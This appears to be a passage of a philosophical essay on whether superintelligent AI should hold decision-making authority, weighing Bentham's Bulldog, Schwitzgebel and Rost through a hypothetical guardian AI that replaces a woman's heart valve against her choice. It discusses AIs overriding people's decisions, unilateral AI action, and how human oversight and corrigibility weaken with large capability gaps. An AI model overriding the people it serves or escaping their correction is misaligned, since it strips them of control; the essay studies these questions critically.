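Bentham's Bulldog wants humanity to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs, because AIs could become more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. There should first be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. They should also be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, coherent, intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and experienced with smaller ones. This would disempower people in some sense, which Bentham's Bulldog compares to voters handing power to representatives.

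Most of the decisions in this argument, such as how to divide the resources of space or prevent catastrophes, affect many others. Taking these over isn't paternalism towards anyone in particular, and the number of beings at stake is meant to outweigh whatever people lose by giving up control. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a compromise in which humans keep nearby resources and a say in the decisions they care about most. The decision about Ines's valve would presumably be one of those.

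Two of the supporting arguments would apply to her, though. Bentham's Bulldog points out that on several plausible views, a system of decision-making should be judged by the quality of its decisions, not by who takes part. Applied to one person's life, this leaves Ines no complaint about the operation, and anyone who accepts Estlund's distinction between an expert and a boss will reject that application. The other argument is that knowing you would want something if you were wiser gives you a reason to bring it about. That may well be true of Ines and the valve. It gives her a reason to book the operation, but we would need another argument to show that the guardian may perform it.

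Schwitzgebel recommends almost the opposite character. His superintelligence is humble, cautious and multilateral. It accepts that it may be wrong, as a philosophy professor may accept that a student understands a point in Kant better, and it seeks other people's approval even for interventions it thinks best. He worries about agents who act alone whenever their own calculations favour acting, because a single dissenter can then bring about what 99 per cent of people oppose. A simple calculation illustrates a similar worry. If twenty AIs each judge a proposal correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently, and any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

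That is an excellent reason to build humble machines. It is also Mill's argument about the outsider's error, and it no longer applies if all twenty are always right. A guardian that knew it was right about Ines would be pretending if it told her it might be wrong. Schwitzgebel's Daoist would still leave her alone, but out of respect for the natural course of things. Neither reason for restraint makes the decision hers, although both would usually keep the guardian from interfering with it.

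Rost asks what it would take for a superintelligence to hold even limited authority. He sets six conditions, all of them necessary:

- legitimacy, which includes explaining why greater ability brings authority;
- accountability to the people it governs;
- corrigibility, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down;
- non-domination, in Pettit's sense;
- subsidiarity, which confines it to what lower levels of government can't do;
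- resilience when institutions come under stress.

Rost finds structural failures on four of the conditions. Better institutions might fix two, by limiting the authority's scope and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two call for new moral and political theory, because citizens can't assess justifications they can't understand, and they can't effectively contest the decisions of something permanently far more capable than they are. He adds that when the capability gap is very large, the conditions stop working as separate safeguards, since they all depend on the same human capacity for oversight.

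These are conditions for governing a population, so they don't settle whether the guardian wrongs Ines by replacing her valve. The closest parallel to her case is subsidiarity, the idea that it is valuable for communities to govern themselves in matters that mainly affect them, even when a higher authority would do it better. Rost notes that if an AI is better than every human institution at every task, the pressure to give it more to do will never end. Subsidiarity is one argument for resisting that pressure. If self-government matters for a single person as it does for a town, Ines could use the same kind of argument to refuse the operation while admitting that the guardian is right about it.
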